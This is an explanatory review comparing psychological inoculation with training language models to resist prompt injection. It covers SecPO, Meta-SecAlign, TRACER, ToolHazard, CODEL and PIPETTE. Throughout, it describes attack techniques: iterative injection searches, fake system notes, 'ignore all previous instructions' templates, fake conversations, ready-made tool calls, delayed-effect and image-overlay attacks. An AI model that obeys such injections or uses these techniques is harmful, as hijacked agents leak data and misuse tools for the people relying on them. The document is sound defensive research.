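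In a third dataset, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave them thoughtful advice. These conversations did not resemble the tests, but training on three million tokens of them reduced misbehaviour to about 1 per cent. Reaching the same rate with test-like dilemmas took about 85 million tokens. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. So the reasons carried over to situations that the training had not covered better than examples that closely matched the test did.

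The reasons alone may not have made the difference. The advice went through several rounds of editing, and in the last one Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, barely lower than with no training, so the quality of the reasoning seems to have been decisive. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why their methods work.

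Their tests also measure whether a model misbehaves on its own initiative, not whether it follows a stranger's instructions. To find out whether reasons help against injections, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same inboxes containing planted injections. One copy would learn from plain summaries, and the other from summaries that briefly explain why instructions in an email carry no authority. If refutation helps models as it does people, the second copy should resist unfamiliar injections better.

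The other study borrows directly from McGuire. In *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection*, Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to decide whether news articles and social media posts were disinformation. Before deciding, each model analysed the text for five kinds of malicious intent, such as undermining public institutions or promoting anti-scientific views. It then received the text again, with its own analysis and a warning that the text might hide malicious intent. The researchers treat the warning as the threat and the analysis as the refutational pre-emption.

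Across five English datasets, the models' average F1 score rose from 0.716 to 0.778. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model catches most of the disinformation and raises few false alarms. The new method also improved on ordinary prompts that already asked the models to reason step by step, so asking for reasoning does not fully explain the gain. But the main comparison adds the warning and the analysis together, so it does not isolate the effect of the warning.

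This is also inoculation in a loose sense. The models analyse the text they are about to judge, rather than a weakened example in advance. Their weights do not change, so the protection disappears when the warning and the analysis are left out of the prompt. The task is also to label a text, whereas an injection succeeds when the model acts on it. Developers have tried adding warnings about injection to prompts, but Chen and colleagues note in the StruQ paper that the best attacks get past them.

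## How strong the training attacks must be

Training on crude injections protects a model much less than training on the best attacks available, so the vaccine analogy does not hold on this point. In the most direct comparison so far, an adaptive attacker beat a model trained on crude injections in 89 per cent of test cases, and beat the same model trained on strong ones in 29 per cent. Few researchers have varied the strength of the attacks used to inoculate people, so it is harder to tell whether people differ from models in this respect.

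### The dose in people

In inoculation research, a dose counts as weak if it does not persuade the person who receives it, either because the argument is poor or because a rebuttal comes with it. McGuire warned in 1964 that the dose must not be strong enough to cause the disease, that is, to persuade the recipient. The dose in Foster's pilot study did persuade some of the students.

*Use of inoculation to foster resistance to credit card marketing* (Compton and Pfau, 2004) was the first study to vary the strength of the attacks systematically, 43 years after McGuire's first experiment. Compton and Pfau tried to protect college students' healthy attitudes to debt against credit card advertisements. They varied the strength of both the counterarguments and the refutations, and the treatment worked best when the two matched. This implies that a strong hostile argument may do no harm if the reply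 is equally strong, and that a strong reply to a weak argument is not ideal.

Two marketing studies from Auckland suggest that the best strength for an inoculating argument depends on how soon the real attack follows. *The Effectiveness of Attitude Inoculation Over Time*, a doctoral thesis, measured people's intention to buy. Strong arguments protected best right after the treatment, but weak ones generally did better later, with a peak at about two weeks. Gadiuta, Marshall and Franklin, in *To Be Heard, Speaking Softly*, also found that strong counter-arguments had a large effect at first, but it soon faded. Marshall appears to have supervised the thesis, so these are probably not independent results.

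Indirect evidence also suggests that people benefit little from resisting a weak attack. Tormala and Petty (2002), in *What Doesn't Kill Me Makes Me Stronger*, had participants argue against a message that contradicted their views. Participants who resisted became more certain of their original view if they believed the message was strong, but their certainty didn't change if they believed it was weak. The extra certainty also affected how well they resisted later attacks. It appeared only in people who noticed that they had resisted, so a message strong enough to persuade them would not have had this benefit.

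These findings are consistent with the idea that the arguments used for inoculation should be strong enough to be taken seriously but too weak to persuade. However, they come from only a handful of studies, mostly in marketing, and none establishes how strong an argument can be before the treatment backfires.

### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training has an explicit rule about strength. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one optimisation problem inside another:

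min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

- θ stands for the model's weights.
- x is an input, such as an image, and y is the correct answer.
- δ is the attacker's change to the input, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make.
- L is the loss, which is large when the model gets the answer wrong.
- E is the average over the training examples.

The inner part (max) searches for the change that raises the current model's loss the most. The outer part (min) then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under that change. The trainer repeats both steps many times, because the worst change for the old weights may be harmless to the updated ones.

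According to Danskin's theorem, if the loss is smooth and the attack used in training is the worst one possible, then adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on that attack also reduces the worst-case loss. Under these conditions, fixing the model against one attack doesn't merely expose it to another. Neither condition holds exactly for neural networks, but the worst-case loss still fell consistently in experiments by Madry and colleagues. The theorem doesn't cover training on an attack that is far from the worst.

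A small linear classifier shows what can go wrong. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a class by the sign of the total. The margin is the total in favour of the correct class, so a positive margin means a correct answer. Suppose that the correct class is the positive one, the margin on a clean input is 0.5, and the two weights are 1.2 and −0.8. Their absolute values sum to 2. If the attacker can change each input by at most ε, the worst attack pushes each one in whichever direction lowers the total:

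worst-case margin = 0.5 − 2ε

With ε = 0.1, the attacker lowers the first input by 0.1, which reduces the margin by 0.12, and raises the second by 0.1, which reduces it by another 0.08. The margin falls to 0.3 and the answer is still correct. With ε = 0.3, the margin falls to −0.1 and the answer is wrong.

A trainer who used only attacks of size 0.1, and stopped once the classifier survived them, would make no further changes to this classifier. To survive attacks of size 0.3, it would need a clean margin above 0.6 or weights whose absolute values sum to less than about 1.67, and training on the weaker attack requires neither.

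A classifier trained against a weak attack might also resist a strong one, depending on how large a margin the training leaves. If the trainer continued after the classifier had passed, and the clean margin rose to 0.8, an attack of size 0.3 would leave a margin of 0.2.

Prompt injections have no equivalent of ε. The strength of an injection's wording can only mean how well it works against a particular model, and this changes as the model trains.

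### The lesson from image classifiers

Early adversarial training for image classifiers created each attack in a single step. The trainer worked out which small change to the pixels would raise the loss fastest, then changed the pixels once in that direction. This finds the worst attack exactly for a linear classifier, but in a deep network the best direction shifts as the pixels change, so a single step can miss the worst attack.

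Classifiers trained like this resisted single-step attacks but remained more vulnerable to attacks made in many small steps, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review. Some classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones, which suggests that the attack's changes to the images revealed the correct labels.

Most of the apparent resistance came from gradient masking, in which the loss surface bends so sharply near the training images that a single step no longer points towards a harmful change. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) describes such a model as having learned to prevent single-step attacks from being generated, though the model was still vulnerable. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) found that single-step attacks raised the loss about as much as multi-step ones early in training,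 but far less by the end. With training on multi-step attacks, the difference between the two stayed small throughout.

Madry and colleagues succeeded by running a multi-step search for attacks against the current model throughout training. Multiple steps may not be essential, since the dropout-scheduling method got comparable results from single-step attacks by preventing the early overfitting. The important requirement seems to be that the attacks keep working against the model as it changes.

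StruQ and Meta-SecAlign were closer to the early approach because their planted instructions came from fixed templates. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that training language models on fixed or weak attacks gives them essentially no protection against adaptive ones.

### A flaw in the preference loss

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues published SecPO, which modifies Meta-SecAlign by training on much stronger attacks and replacing the DPO loss.

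The trouble with DPO is the frozen copy of the undefended model, which is there to stop the model in training from drifting too far. Under certain assumptions, minimising the DPO loss is equivalent to maximising

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x) )

Here r rewards secure responses, and KL measures how much the trained model's probabilities for responses to x differ from the frozen copy's. In the omelette example, x includes the planted question about yoga, which the frozen copy tends to answer. The second term therefore penalises the model for abandoning the behaviour the training is supposed to remove.

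Chen and colleagues asked what the ideal model to stay close to would be. It would respond to ordinary inputs exactly as the undefended model does, and to doctored inputs as if the injection were not there. No such model exists, but its responses to the training examples are easy to obtain. The trainer planted the yoga question, so the trainer can remove it and use the undefended model's response to the clean input as the ideal response to the doctored one.

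The SecPO loss uses this in place of the old comparison. With c for the clean version of the input, and the other symbols as before, it is:

L = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | c) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | c) ) ] )

SecPO differs from DPO only in that the frozen copy receives c instead of x. For a single pair of responses, both losses push the weights in the same direction, but SecPO pushes harder when the injection had a strong effect on the undefended model.

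Suppose planting the yoga question raises the undefended model's odds of writing about yoga rather than omelettes by a factor of e³⁰, or about ten trillion. Under DPO, this pair starts with a loss of 0.69 and an influence (1 − σ) of 0.5, like every other pair. Under SecPO, with β at 0.1, the number inside σ starts at −3 instead of 0, so the loss is 3.05 and the influence is 0.95.

Now suppose that training makes the recipe twice as probable and the history of yoga a million times less probable, as in the earlier DPO example. The pair's influence on training has then fallen to 0.19 under DPO but is still 0.82 under SecPO. The two losses would be identical for this pair if the planted question had not affected the undefended model's preference. Raising DPO's learning rate would not have the same effect as SecPO, because it would increase every pair's influence equally.

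Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with each loss on the same data in the same order. Training lowered the average log-probability of the attacker's response to about −400 with DPO and about −700 with SecPO. The mathematical argument for SecPO depends on an assumption about preferences that the training pairs may not satisfy, so the case for it rests mainly on experiments.

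### The best of 240 attacks

SecPO's other change was to search for strong attacks during training. OpenAI's IH-Challenge had already trained a model against attacks revised through this kind of search, but SecPO publishes its recipe and measures each change's contribution separately.

The search starts with the kind of example Meta-SecAlign uses, a task with an unrelated instruction planted in its data.

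1. Eight versions of the planted instruction go into the data, each built on a different template, such as a claim of authority or an appeal to urgency.
2. The current version of the model responds to all eight.
3. A second language model, the judge, scores each response from 1 to 10 for how far it carries out the planted instruction, and suggests improvements.
4. A third model, the attacker, reads the scores and suggestions and writes eight new versions.
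5. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the version with the highest score goes into the training example.

The preferred and rejected responses stay the same throughout. The winning version from the search goes into training whether or not it fooled the model. The model then trains on this batch of examples, and the search for the next batch runs against the updated model.

In one of the resulting examples, the user asks for a program that finds prime numbers, and the data gives the range. The planted text is worded as a system note that requires a final validation step once the code is ready, which is to display an anagram of "fire". This is much more deceptive than a bare question about yoga because it presents the extra request as part of the user's task.

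The whole run involved about 4.6 million attempts across 19,157 examples. It took only 18 hours on 16 processors, mainly because the attempts for many examples can run at the same time.

Chen and colleagues also tried a search that needed less computation, which adjusted the numbers that represent words inside the model instead of the words themselves. After DPO training on these attacks, the model had a static attack success rate of 2.2 to 7.0 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent after training on plain injections. Searching for ten steps instead of five lowered the rate, but in one version the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 45.2 to 25.9 per cent. An attacker who sends an email can't put arbitrary numbers into the model, so this search may have made the training attacks stronger in a way that real attacks never are.

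### What each change contributed

The main test used SEP, a benchmark of text tasks with unrelated instructions planted in the data. The static test used six fixed attacks on each of 9,160 cases. The adaptive tests used 1,024 cases and three attack methods not used in training. Two of these methods searched for a working injection with up to 800 attempts per case, one by evolving its best candidates (genetic search) and the other by branching out from them (tree search). For the third, Chen and colleagues trained a separate attacking model against each defended model and gave it ten attempts per case. An attack counted as successful only if all nine automated judgements agreed.

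The table gives the attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Test attack | No defence | Plain training attacks, DPO loss (Meta-SecAlign) | Strong training attacks, DPO loss | Strong training attacks, SecPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 98.1% | 1.8% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Genetic search | 100.0% | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Tree search | 100.0% | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Trained attacker | 98.7% | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |

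The two DPO columns differ only in the strength of the training attacks. Training on strong attacks cut the success of genetic search by about two thirds, and the SecPO loss then cut the remaining success by more than half. The model's average score on six tests of ordinary ability hardly changed, at 47.3 per cent for Meta-SecAlign and 47.5 per cent for the full method.

The static test missed almost all of this. Meta-SecAlign looked nearly perfect on it, and strong training attacks appeared to make the model slightly worse. A developer who relied on the static test would have had no reason to run the search.

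Chen and colleagues did not run these three adaptive tests on the SecPO loss with plain training attacks, so it is unclear how much the new loss achieves without strong ones. SecPO also does not help against every attack. They ran two further attacks that require access to the model's internals. Among models trained on strong attacks, switching from DPO to SecPO lowered the success rate of one from 8.7 to 5.8 per cent, but the other's rose from 9.7 to 10.6 per cent.

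### Reusing saved attacks

The history of image classifiers suggests that a trainer has to search for new attacks against each model. To test whether this is necessary, Chen and colleagues saved the final attacks from the Llama run and used them to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, with no further search. Qwen generated its own preferred and rejected responses. The training took seven hours on eight processors.

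| Test attack on Qwen3.6-27B | Plain training attacks, DPO loss (Meta-SecAlign) | Saved strong attacks, DPO loss | Saved strong attacks, SecPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 2.9% | 5.5% | 1.8% |
| Genetic search | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Tree search | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Trained attacker | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

With the SecPO loss, saved attacks protected the larger model about as well as fresh ones had protected the smaller one. With DPO, saved attacks gave much less protection against the two search methods. This may mean that a better loss makes training on attacks not designed for the model more effective, but the two models differ in too many ways to be sure. The larger model also resisted attacks better when working as an agent with tools.

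The cleanest evidence on attack strength comes from an experiment with SecOPD, a different training method meant for models that reason before they answer. Chen and colleagues used it to train two copies of Qwen3.6-27B on datasets that differed only in the planted instructions. Genetic search succeeded in 86.7 per cent of cases against the copy trained on plain instructions and in 34.4 per cent against the copy trained on the saved strong attacks.

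Strong training attacks helped with two models and three losses or training methods, although nobody has tested every combination. The results with saved attacks weaken the strictest version of the lesson from image classifiers, because an attack found by searching against one model can still be strong enough to train another, at least when both work with ordinary language. But attackers can study a fixed set of attacks, and the set can't adjust to weaknesses that only the new model has.

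### Why a model can take the full dose

Researchers weaken the argument they show people because people learn from an argument as they are exposed to it. A student who finds the case against yearly check-ups convincing has already changed position by the time the researcher refutes it, and the researcher then has to change the student's mind back. The researcher can offer a good reply but can't make anyone accept it.

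In a model, following an instruction and learning from it are separate. During the SecPO search, the model might carry out the planted instruction dozens of times for a single example without changing, because producing a response doesn't alter its weights. The weights change only in the training step, where the trainer decides what to reward and doesn't have to convince the model. However persuasive the planted request for an anagram is, the target is still a program that finds prime numbers.

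An injection that fools the model during the search is more useful for training, because training concentrates on examples where the wrong response is still likely. In psychological inoculation, by contrast, an argument that persuades people has failed to inoculate them.

Compton and Pfau's result makes this contrast less sharp. If people benefit most when the refutation is as strong as the argument, strong arguments may be safe for them too, as long as the refutation is good enough. On this view, training a model is the extreme case, in which the right answer always prevails. But the human evidence comes mainly from one study, and it doesn't suggest that the benefit keeps growing as the arguments get stronger.

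The trainer also has to know the right answer in order to impose it. When an attacker plants an instruction that isn't part of the user's task, the trainer can use the response to the clean input as the right answer. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead plant false information, such as a fake bug report that leads an assistant to install a harmful package without telling it to. The assistant may need real bug reports to do its job, so it shouldn't ignore them all. The model then has to judge whether a claim is true, as McGuire's students did, and the trainer can't determine that by deleting the attacker's text.

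### Attackers who try harder

A sceptic could say that all training attacks are weak by the standard that matters, because even the best of 240 attempts by one inexpensive attacking model is weaker than what a determined attacker could find with more time, a better model or a new method. Chen and colleagues accept that stronger future attacks may defeat their model, and existing attacks still defeated it in 12 or 13 per cent of cases in the search tests.

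However, the test attacks were stronger than the training attacks in one respect, since they had up to 800 attempts instead of 240, and the defended models still resisted them in most cases. A training attack therefore doesn't have to match the strongest attack the model will face. This is the part of the vaccine analogy that still holds, and the linear example shows how it can happen if training leaves a larger margin than the training attack requires. That margin is limited, though, and training on plain injections left very little.

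The search also became less useful as training went on, and against the model trained with SecPO it rarely found an effective injection after step 30 of about 75. The later training attacks were therefore weak relative to the model, even though they came from the same search. A better attacking model might have kept finding weaknesses and made the final model stronger, but this would have to be tested.

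Chen and colleagues hope that defenders can keep an advantage. Several leading commercial models now refuse to help build injections, so developers with special access could train against stronger attackers than criminals can use. But Chen and colleagues found that several Chinese models, including Kimi K3.1-Pro and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, would still help. Any advantage would last only as long as the models that refuse are clearly better at attacking than those that don't.

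Stronger training may also make attacks more expensive. In a test on 80 agent tasks, the average successful attack cost $5.92 against Meta-SecAlign and $34.90 against the SecPO model. These averages exclude failed attacks, and the SecPO average covers only seven successes, so it is a rough figure. A cost of $35 would also not deter an attacker seeking a company's bank details.

The experiments also compare only two strengths of text attack, plain injections and the best of 240 attempts. Training on the stronger attacks worked much better, but the experiments don't show whether the best of 20 would have worked nearly as well, or the best of 2,000 much better. Training copies of one model on the best of 8, 40, 240 and 1,000 attempts, with the same loss, would show when extra attempts start to help less.

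## Whether protection spreads to new techniques

Training on simulated injections usually gives a model some protection against kinds of attack that the training left out, though less than against the kinds it included, as one would expect from the vaccine analogy. The amount of protection varies widely with what is new about the attack and how diverse the training attacks were. In people, the first formal test of the same question found an effect so small that it may not be cross-protection at all.

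### From one argument to another

An inoculation message is refutational-same if it answers the arguments used in the later attack, and refutational-different if it answers other arguments. Suppose a message answers the objection that yearly check-ups would overwhelm medical facilities, but the attack claims that check-ups cause needless worry. Readers have no prepared answer to that claim, so any resistance they show is cross-protection.

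Parker and colleagues studied whether cross-protection also extends to related attitudes that the inoculation message never mentions. For example, a text defending check-ups might make readers harder to talk out of a vaccination. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022) refer to "some evidence" for this kind of spread in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*.

Researchers expect protection from technique-based inoculation to spread much further, because the topics of online misinformation keep changing while the techniques mostly stay the same. But some false claims use none of the techniques that a lesson covers, and nobody had formally tested whether the lesson helps with those.

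Roozenbeek and colleagues ran two experiments inside the game *Bad News* in 2020, with 2,188 players across both. In the first, 1,216 players rated the reliability of nine social media posts on a seven-point scale before and after playing. Six posts were real examples of misinformation, each using one of the six techniques the game teaches. A seventh made a false claim about the coronavirus, and the other two came from news agencies. The average rating of the seven misinformation posts fell from 2.58 to 2.22, an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.37.

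In the second experiment, 972 players judged the accuracy of headlines from earlier studies. None of the headlines explicitly used a technique from the game. Ratings of the false headlines fell too, but with a d of only 0.10, which means that about 54 per cent of the ratings after the game were below the average from before it, compared with 50 per cent if the game had no effect.

Neither experiment had a control group, so ratings might have fallen a little because people saw the same headlines twice or guessed what the researchers hoped to find. This matters less for the taught techniques, because the controlled comparison with *Tetris* had already found an effect of around 0.6, but it matters a lot for an effect of 0.10. In the first experiment, ratings of the two real news posts also fell with a d of 0.10, even though those posts contained no manipulation to resist. The players were also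 self-selected. The result is consistent with either slight cross-protection or none.

### New wording and new packaging

The smallest change from a model's training attacks is the same attack in different words. *TRACER* (Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on school mathematics problems. After solving a problem, the model received a text meant to change its answer. The text contained a false chain of reasoning, a supposedly verified answer, or an order to ignore its earlier work. An attack succeeded if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one. This criterion is looser than in most research on injection because it counts a model that is merely confused as hijacked.

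Mishra and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning to keep a correct answer when the new text was invalid and to correct a wrong one when the text was valid. The table gives the success rates of attacks placed inside a retrieved document.

| Test attack | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Original templates | 65.5% | 6.1% |
| Paraphrases left out of training | 62.7% | 10.0% |
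| Attacks that escalate to suit the channel | 68.8% | 18.1% |
| Attacks written with the defence in mind | 70.0% | 23.8% |

The model had clearly learned more than specific sentences. The difference between 6.1 and 10.0 per cent could be due to chance, since the lower figure comes from 10 successes in 164 problems. But a paraphrase keeps the idea of the original attack, and protection weakened as the attacks differed more from the templates. Mishra and colleagues add that their tests don't cover attackers who optimise freely or attack over several turns.

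Where an attack appeared mattered more than its wording. Mishra and colleagues tested six snapshots of a model that had trained only on attacks in follow-up chat messages. Such attacks succeeded 18 per cent of the time, but the same text succeeded 53 per cent of the time when the researchers put it in retrieved documents.

Training on documents lowered the attack success rate to 6.1 per cent for documents, but only to about 26 per cent for tool outputs and for messages from other AI agents. Training on tool outputs gave weaker but more even protection, with success rates of 15.0 to 20.2 per cent across all four kinds of packaging. Training on a mixture of documents and tool outputs gave the lowest average for a model of this size, at 13.9 per cent, and did slightly better on documents than training on documents alone.

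Mishra and colleagues suggest that a document carries more authority than a casual message, but they note that the two also differ in formatting and position. Whatever the cause, the model had learned something narrower than "don't take orders from outside text".

### New strategies

In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) left entire strategies out of training. They used language models to build simulated workplaces, such as a hospital records system and an online shop, and used six templates to plant instructions in these workplaces. They then trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, on three of the templates and tested it on the other three.

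The training templates were a blunt order to ignore all previous instructions, a note written as if from the user, and a rule followed by a "check" showing that the rule was not yet satisfied. The unseen templates were a fake conversation in which the assistant had already agreed to pause its task, a fake marking scheme that counted the task as failed without the extra step, and a note containing a ready-made tool call for the assistant to copy.

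| Training | Attack success rate on the three unseen strategies |
|---|---|
| None | 37.19% |
| Ordinary tasks without attacks | 28.75% |
| Attacks using the three other strategies | 26.92% |
| Attacks using all six strategies | 25.45% |

Training on all six strategies lowered the rate by 11.74 percentage points. Training on only three, none of which appeared in the test, lowered it by 10.27 points, about 87 per cent as much. Mou and colleagues conclude that the model had not merely memorised its training attacks.

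But most of this gain came from practice on ordinary tasks, which alone lowered the rate to 28.75 per cent, perhaps because the model got better at carrying a task through. From that baseline, training on attacks that used three strategies lowered the rate by 1.83 points, and training on all six lowered it by 3.30, so only about 55 per cent of the gain from attack training carried over to new techniques. Even this figure is shaky, because on a benchmark of 87 tasks, 1.83 points across three strategies amounts to roughly five attacked tasks.

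The unseen strategies were also not entirely new. The note with the ready-made tool call opens with the same sentences as the training note supposedly from the user, and the fake conversation contains one of those sentences. A quarter of the attacks still succeeded after training on all six strategies, so there was not much protection to spread.

The same model's results on AgentDojo are more impressive. Its attack success rate fell from 29.16 per cent to 27.08 after ordinary practice, and to 18.34 after training on attacks. This is good evidence that protection carries over to new tasks and tools, but weaker evidence that it carries over to new attack strategies, because AgentDojo uses at least one kind of attack that the training covered.

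### Attackers that adapt

Templates also can't show what an attacker would invent after encountering the defence. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) started with a simple version of this problem by rewriting 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand. They kept the attacker's goal, the position of the injection and the tool to be misused. But where the originals ordered the agent to act, the new versions made the harmful action look like part of a plausible workflow and placed it after several sensible steps.

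Successful attacks against Meta-SecAlign rose from 3 of 48 to 10. Against TSGuard, a separate safeguard that checks an agent's actions, they rose from 4 to 26, almost as many as with no defence.

Yang and colleagues propose CODEL, a method that adds such attacks to the training. In each round, a search program looks for injections that still work against the current model, varying their timing, technique and wording. The model then trains on these injections, and the next search targets the updated model.

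The search prefers attacks whose effects appear late. It arranges the options as a tree and chooses the branch with the highest score:

score = (s / n) · d + C · √(ln N / n)

- n is the number of attempts on this branch so far, and s is the number that succeeded.
- d is the average delay of the successful attempts. The delay is the number of steps between the injection and the agent's first departure from its task, divided by the length of the run.
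- N is the number of attempts on the parent branch.
- C is a constant that controls how much the search explores.

Suppose a run has ten steps and the injection appears at step 3. An attack that always works and diverts the agent at step 4 has a delay of 0.1 and contributes 0.1 to the score. An attack that works half the time and diverts the agent at step 7 has a delay of 0.4 and contributes 0.2. The search therefore favours the slower attack. The second part of the formula directs the search towards branches with few attempts so far.

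This training lowered the attack success rate from 36.4 to 4.2 per cent on three public benchmarks. But Yang and colleagues themselves describe the attacks in such benchmarks as static and explicit, so the result is weak evidence that the training protects against an attacker who adapts to the trained model.

Better evidence comes from studies that train against one method of attack and test with another. The SecPO experiments did this, and the model still resisted most attacks from three unfamiliar methods. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *PIPETTE*. They collected training attacks from a model that learned to attack through reinforcement learning, then tested the defended models with two search methods that made up to 250 attempts on each of 40 tasks. The success rate of the more successful search method fell from 70.0 to 5.0 per cent for Qwen3.6-27B, and from 92.5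 to 10.0 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI had already trained on an instruction hierarchy.

Protection can therefore spread to attackers that work quite differently from those used in training. But the attacking model in these tests was small, and He and colleagues expect that attacks with a larger budget might break more tasks.

### New tasks and images

SecPO has shown the widest spread of protection so far. All its training examples were text tasks without tools or images. Chen and colleagues then tested the larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, on tasks with tools and tasks with images.

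| Test | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, up to 800 adaptive attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| DTaP, strong static attacks on agents | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| Image attack to steal personal information | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Image attack to trigger a harmful tool call | 96.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Image attack on an OpenClaw agent | 80.0% | 92.0% | 0.0% |

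DTaP is a benchmark with 1,838 usable cases from 12 fields of work. In 481 of them, the planted instruction closely resembles the user's own task. In one, the user asks for a diagnosis, and the planted text asks for a wrong but medically plausible one. SecPO's model gave the right diagnosis, and Meta-SecAlign's gave a wrong one. Across the 481 cases, attacks succeeded 12.3 per cent of the time against SecPO and 55.1 per cent against Meta-SecAlign. In 123 cases where attackers planted several injections in one task, SecPO's model failed 4 times and Meta-SecAlign's 41 times.

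In the image tests, the attacker writes instructions on top of a picture and revises them over up to 1,600 attempts. Chen and colleagues had not aimed to defend against this attack and call the result surprising. The result makes sense if the model learned to judge an instruction by its source, whether the instruction is in text or in a picture.

That can't be the full explanation, because Meta-SecAlign marks untrusted material in the same way and trains on the same text tasks, yet its protection hardly spread to images. The models differ in the strength of the training attacks and in the loss, so one or both of these differences must have made the learned rule broad enough to cover kinds of attack not used in training.

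SecPO succeeded with images, whereas TRACER's model failed to apply what it learned from chat messages to documents. One possible reason is that SecPO reserves a marked section for untrusted material, while the packaging in TRACER is only text. But the difference could also arise because TRACER's model was about nine times smaller and its training attacks came from templates.

### More attacks or more kinds of attack

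Developers often collect training attacks by running an automated attack tool and keeping every injection that works. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reports evidence from the PIPETTE study that finding more working injections does not necessarily produce a better defence.

He and colleagues ran two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. Both tools use reinforcement learning to train an attacking model. The researchers then trained copies of Qwen3-4B on each tool's collection of attacks and tested them with three unfamiliar attacks on 40 new tasks. They did the same with a collection from their own tool, which rewards variety. One version of the training used reinforcement learning, and the other taught the model to copy what it had done when there was no attack. The last two columns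 of the table give the success rate of the most successful test attack.

| Source of the training attacks | Practice tasks broken | Working injections | Worst case after reinforcement learning | Worst case after copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| PIPETTE | 70.54% | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |

PISmith broke twice as many practice tasks as RL-Hammer, but reinforcement learning on its larger collection of attacks left the model easier to hijack. He and colleagues believe this happened because the tools kept finding the same attack. Once an attacking model finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it can collect its reward by repeating it on every task.

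Both tools already had measures to encourage variety, but these were based on wording. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025), the paper that introduced RL-Hammer, reports that attacking models tend to game rewards for varied wording, which they can do by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text while using the same trick.

PIPETTE's tool instead asks how an injection diverts the agent. A language model describes the trick in each successful injection in general terms, without details such as names or account numbers. The program condenses these descriptions into a list of recurring techniques. Another language model then rates how fully the list explains each new injection, and the attacker receives an extra reward:

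extra reward = w · (1 − E)

Here w is 1 if the injection works and 0 if it doesn't, and E runs from 0 (the list explains nothing) to 1 (it explains everything). Suppose the list already contains the trick of declaring the task finished. An email that says the inbox summary is complete and the assistant should now forward the seating plan has E near 1 and earns almost nothing extra. If the email instead presents forwarding the plan as an open item on a to-do list, E is low and the reward is close to 1. The program regularly updates the list, so the attacker can't keep earning the reward with the to-do trick.

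With this reward, the largest collection gave the best protection in all four comparisons, two with Qwen3-4B and two with another small model, Llama 3.1 8B. So using many attacks does no harm in itself, but their number is a poor guide to how much a model will learn from them.

The result that made the news is less certain. The rates of 47.5 and 27.5 per cent represent 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of 40. PISmith's collection also did worse in both comparisons using Llama, but only by one or two tasks, and with Qwen3-4B it did better by one task when the model learned by copying. As Zorz points out, the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already worked against the undefended model, so the rates are higher than they would be for typical tasks.

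It is also uncertain whether repetition explains the result. He et al. checked how well each collection's techniques explained a family of attacks that was new to all the tools. PIPETTE's score on Qwen3-4B reached about 0.60, while RL-Hammer's stalled near 0.20 and PISmith's stopped improving early. Both older collections therefore lacked variety, so a lack of variety doesn't explain why the larger one did worse. The collections also differed in size and sampling, and nobody has compared the language model's ratings with human ones. A cleaner test would use training collections of equal size that differ only in the number of techniques.

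### What counts as a new technique

In research on misinformation, a technique is a method of persuasion that many claims can share. Research on injection has no agreed definition. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents another automated attack tool, defines a technique as a way of constructing the injected text. *SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of injections, lists both emotional appeals and rewording as techniques. TRACER's paraphrases were new techniques by *SoK*'s standard, but by PIPETTE's they were new only if they diverted the model in a new way.

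A developer could therefore report protection against "unseen techniques" after testing little more than synonyms. *AutoPI* also warns that a test that omits a technique can overstate a model's robustness, even if its attacks adapt well within the techniques it includes.

This makes it hard to compare people with models. In *Bad News*, the effect on headlines without a taught technique was 27 per cent of the effect on posts with one (0.10 / 0.37). In ToolHazard, 87 per cent of the gain carried over. These figures do not show that protection spreads three times as well in models.

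The human figure is a ratio of effect sizes from two experiments that used different headlines and asked different questions. An effect size also depends on how many ratings the researchers average. No single post in the first experiment had a d above 0.27, but the average of seven posts had a d of 0.37, because averaging removes some of the noise. The model figure is a ratio of differences between attack success rates, and subtracting the effect of practice without attacks lowers it to 55 per cent. The human figure can't be corrected in the same way, because no group played a different game.

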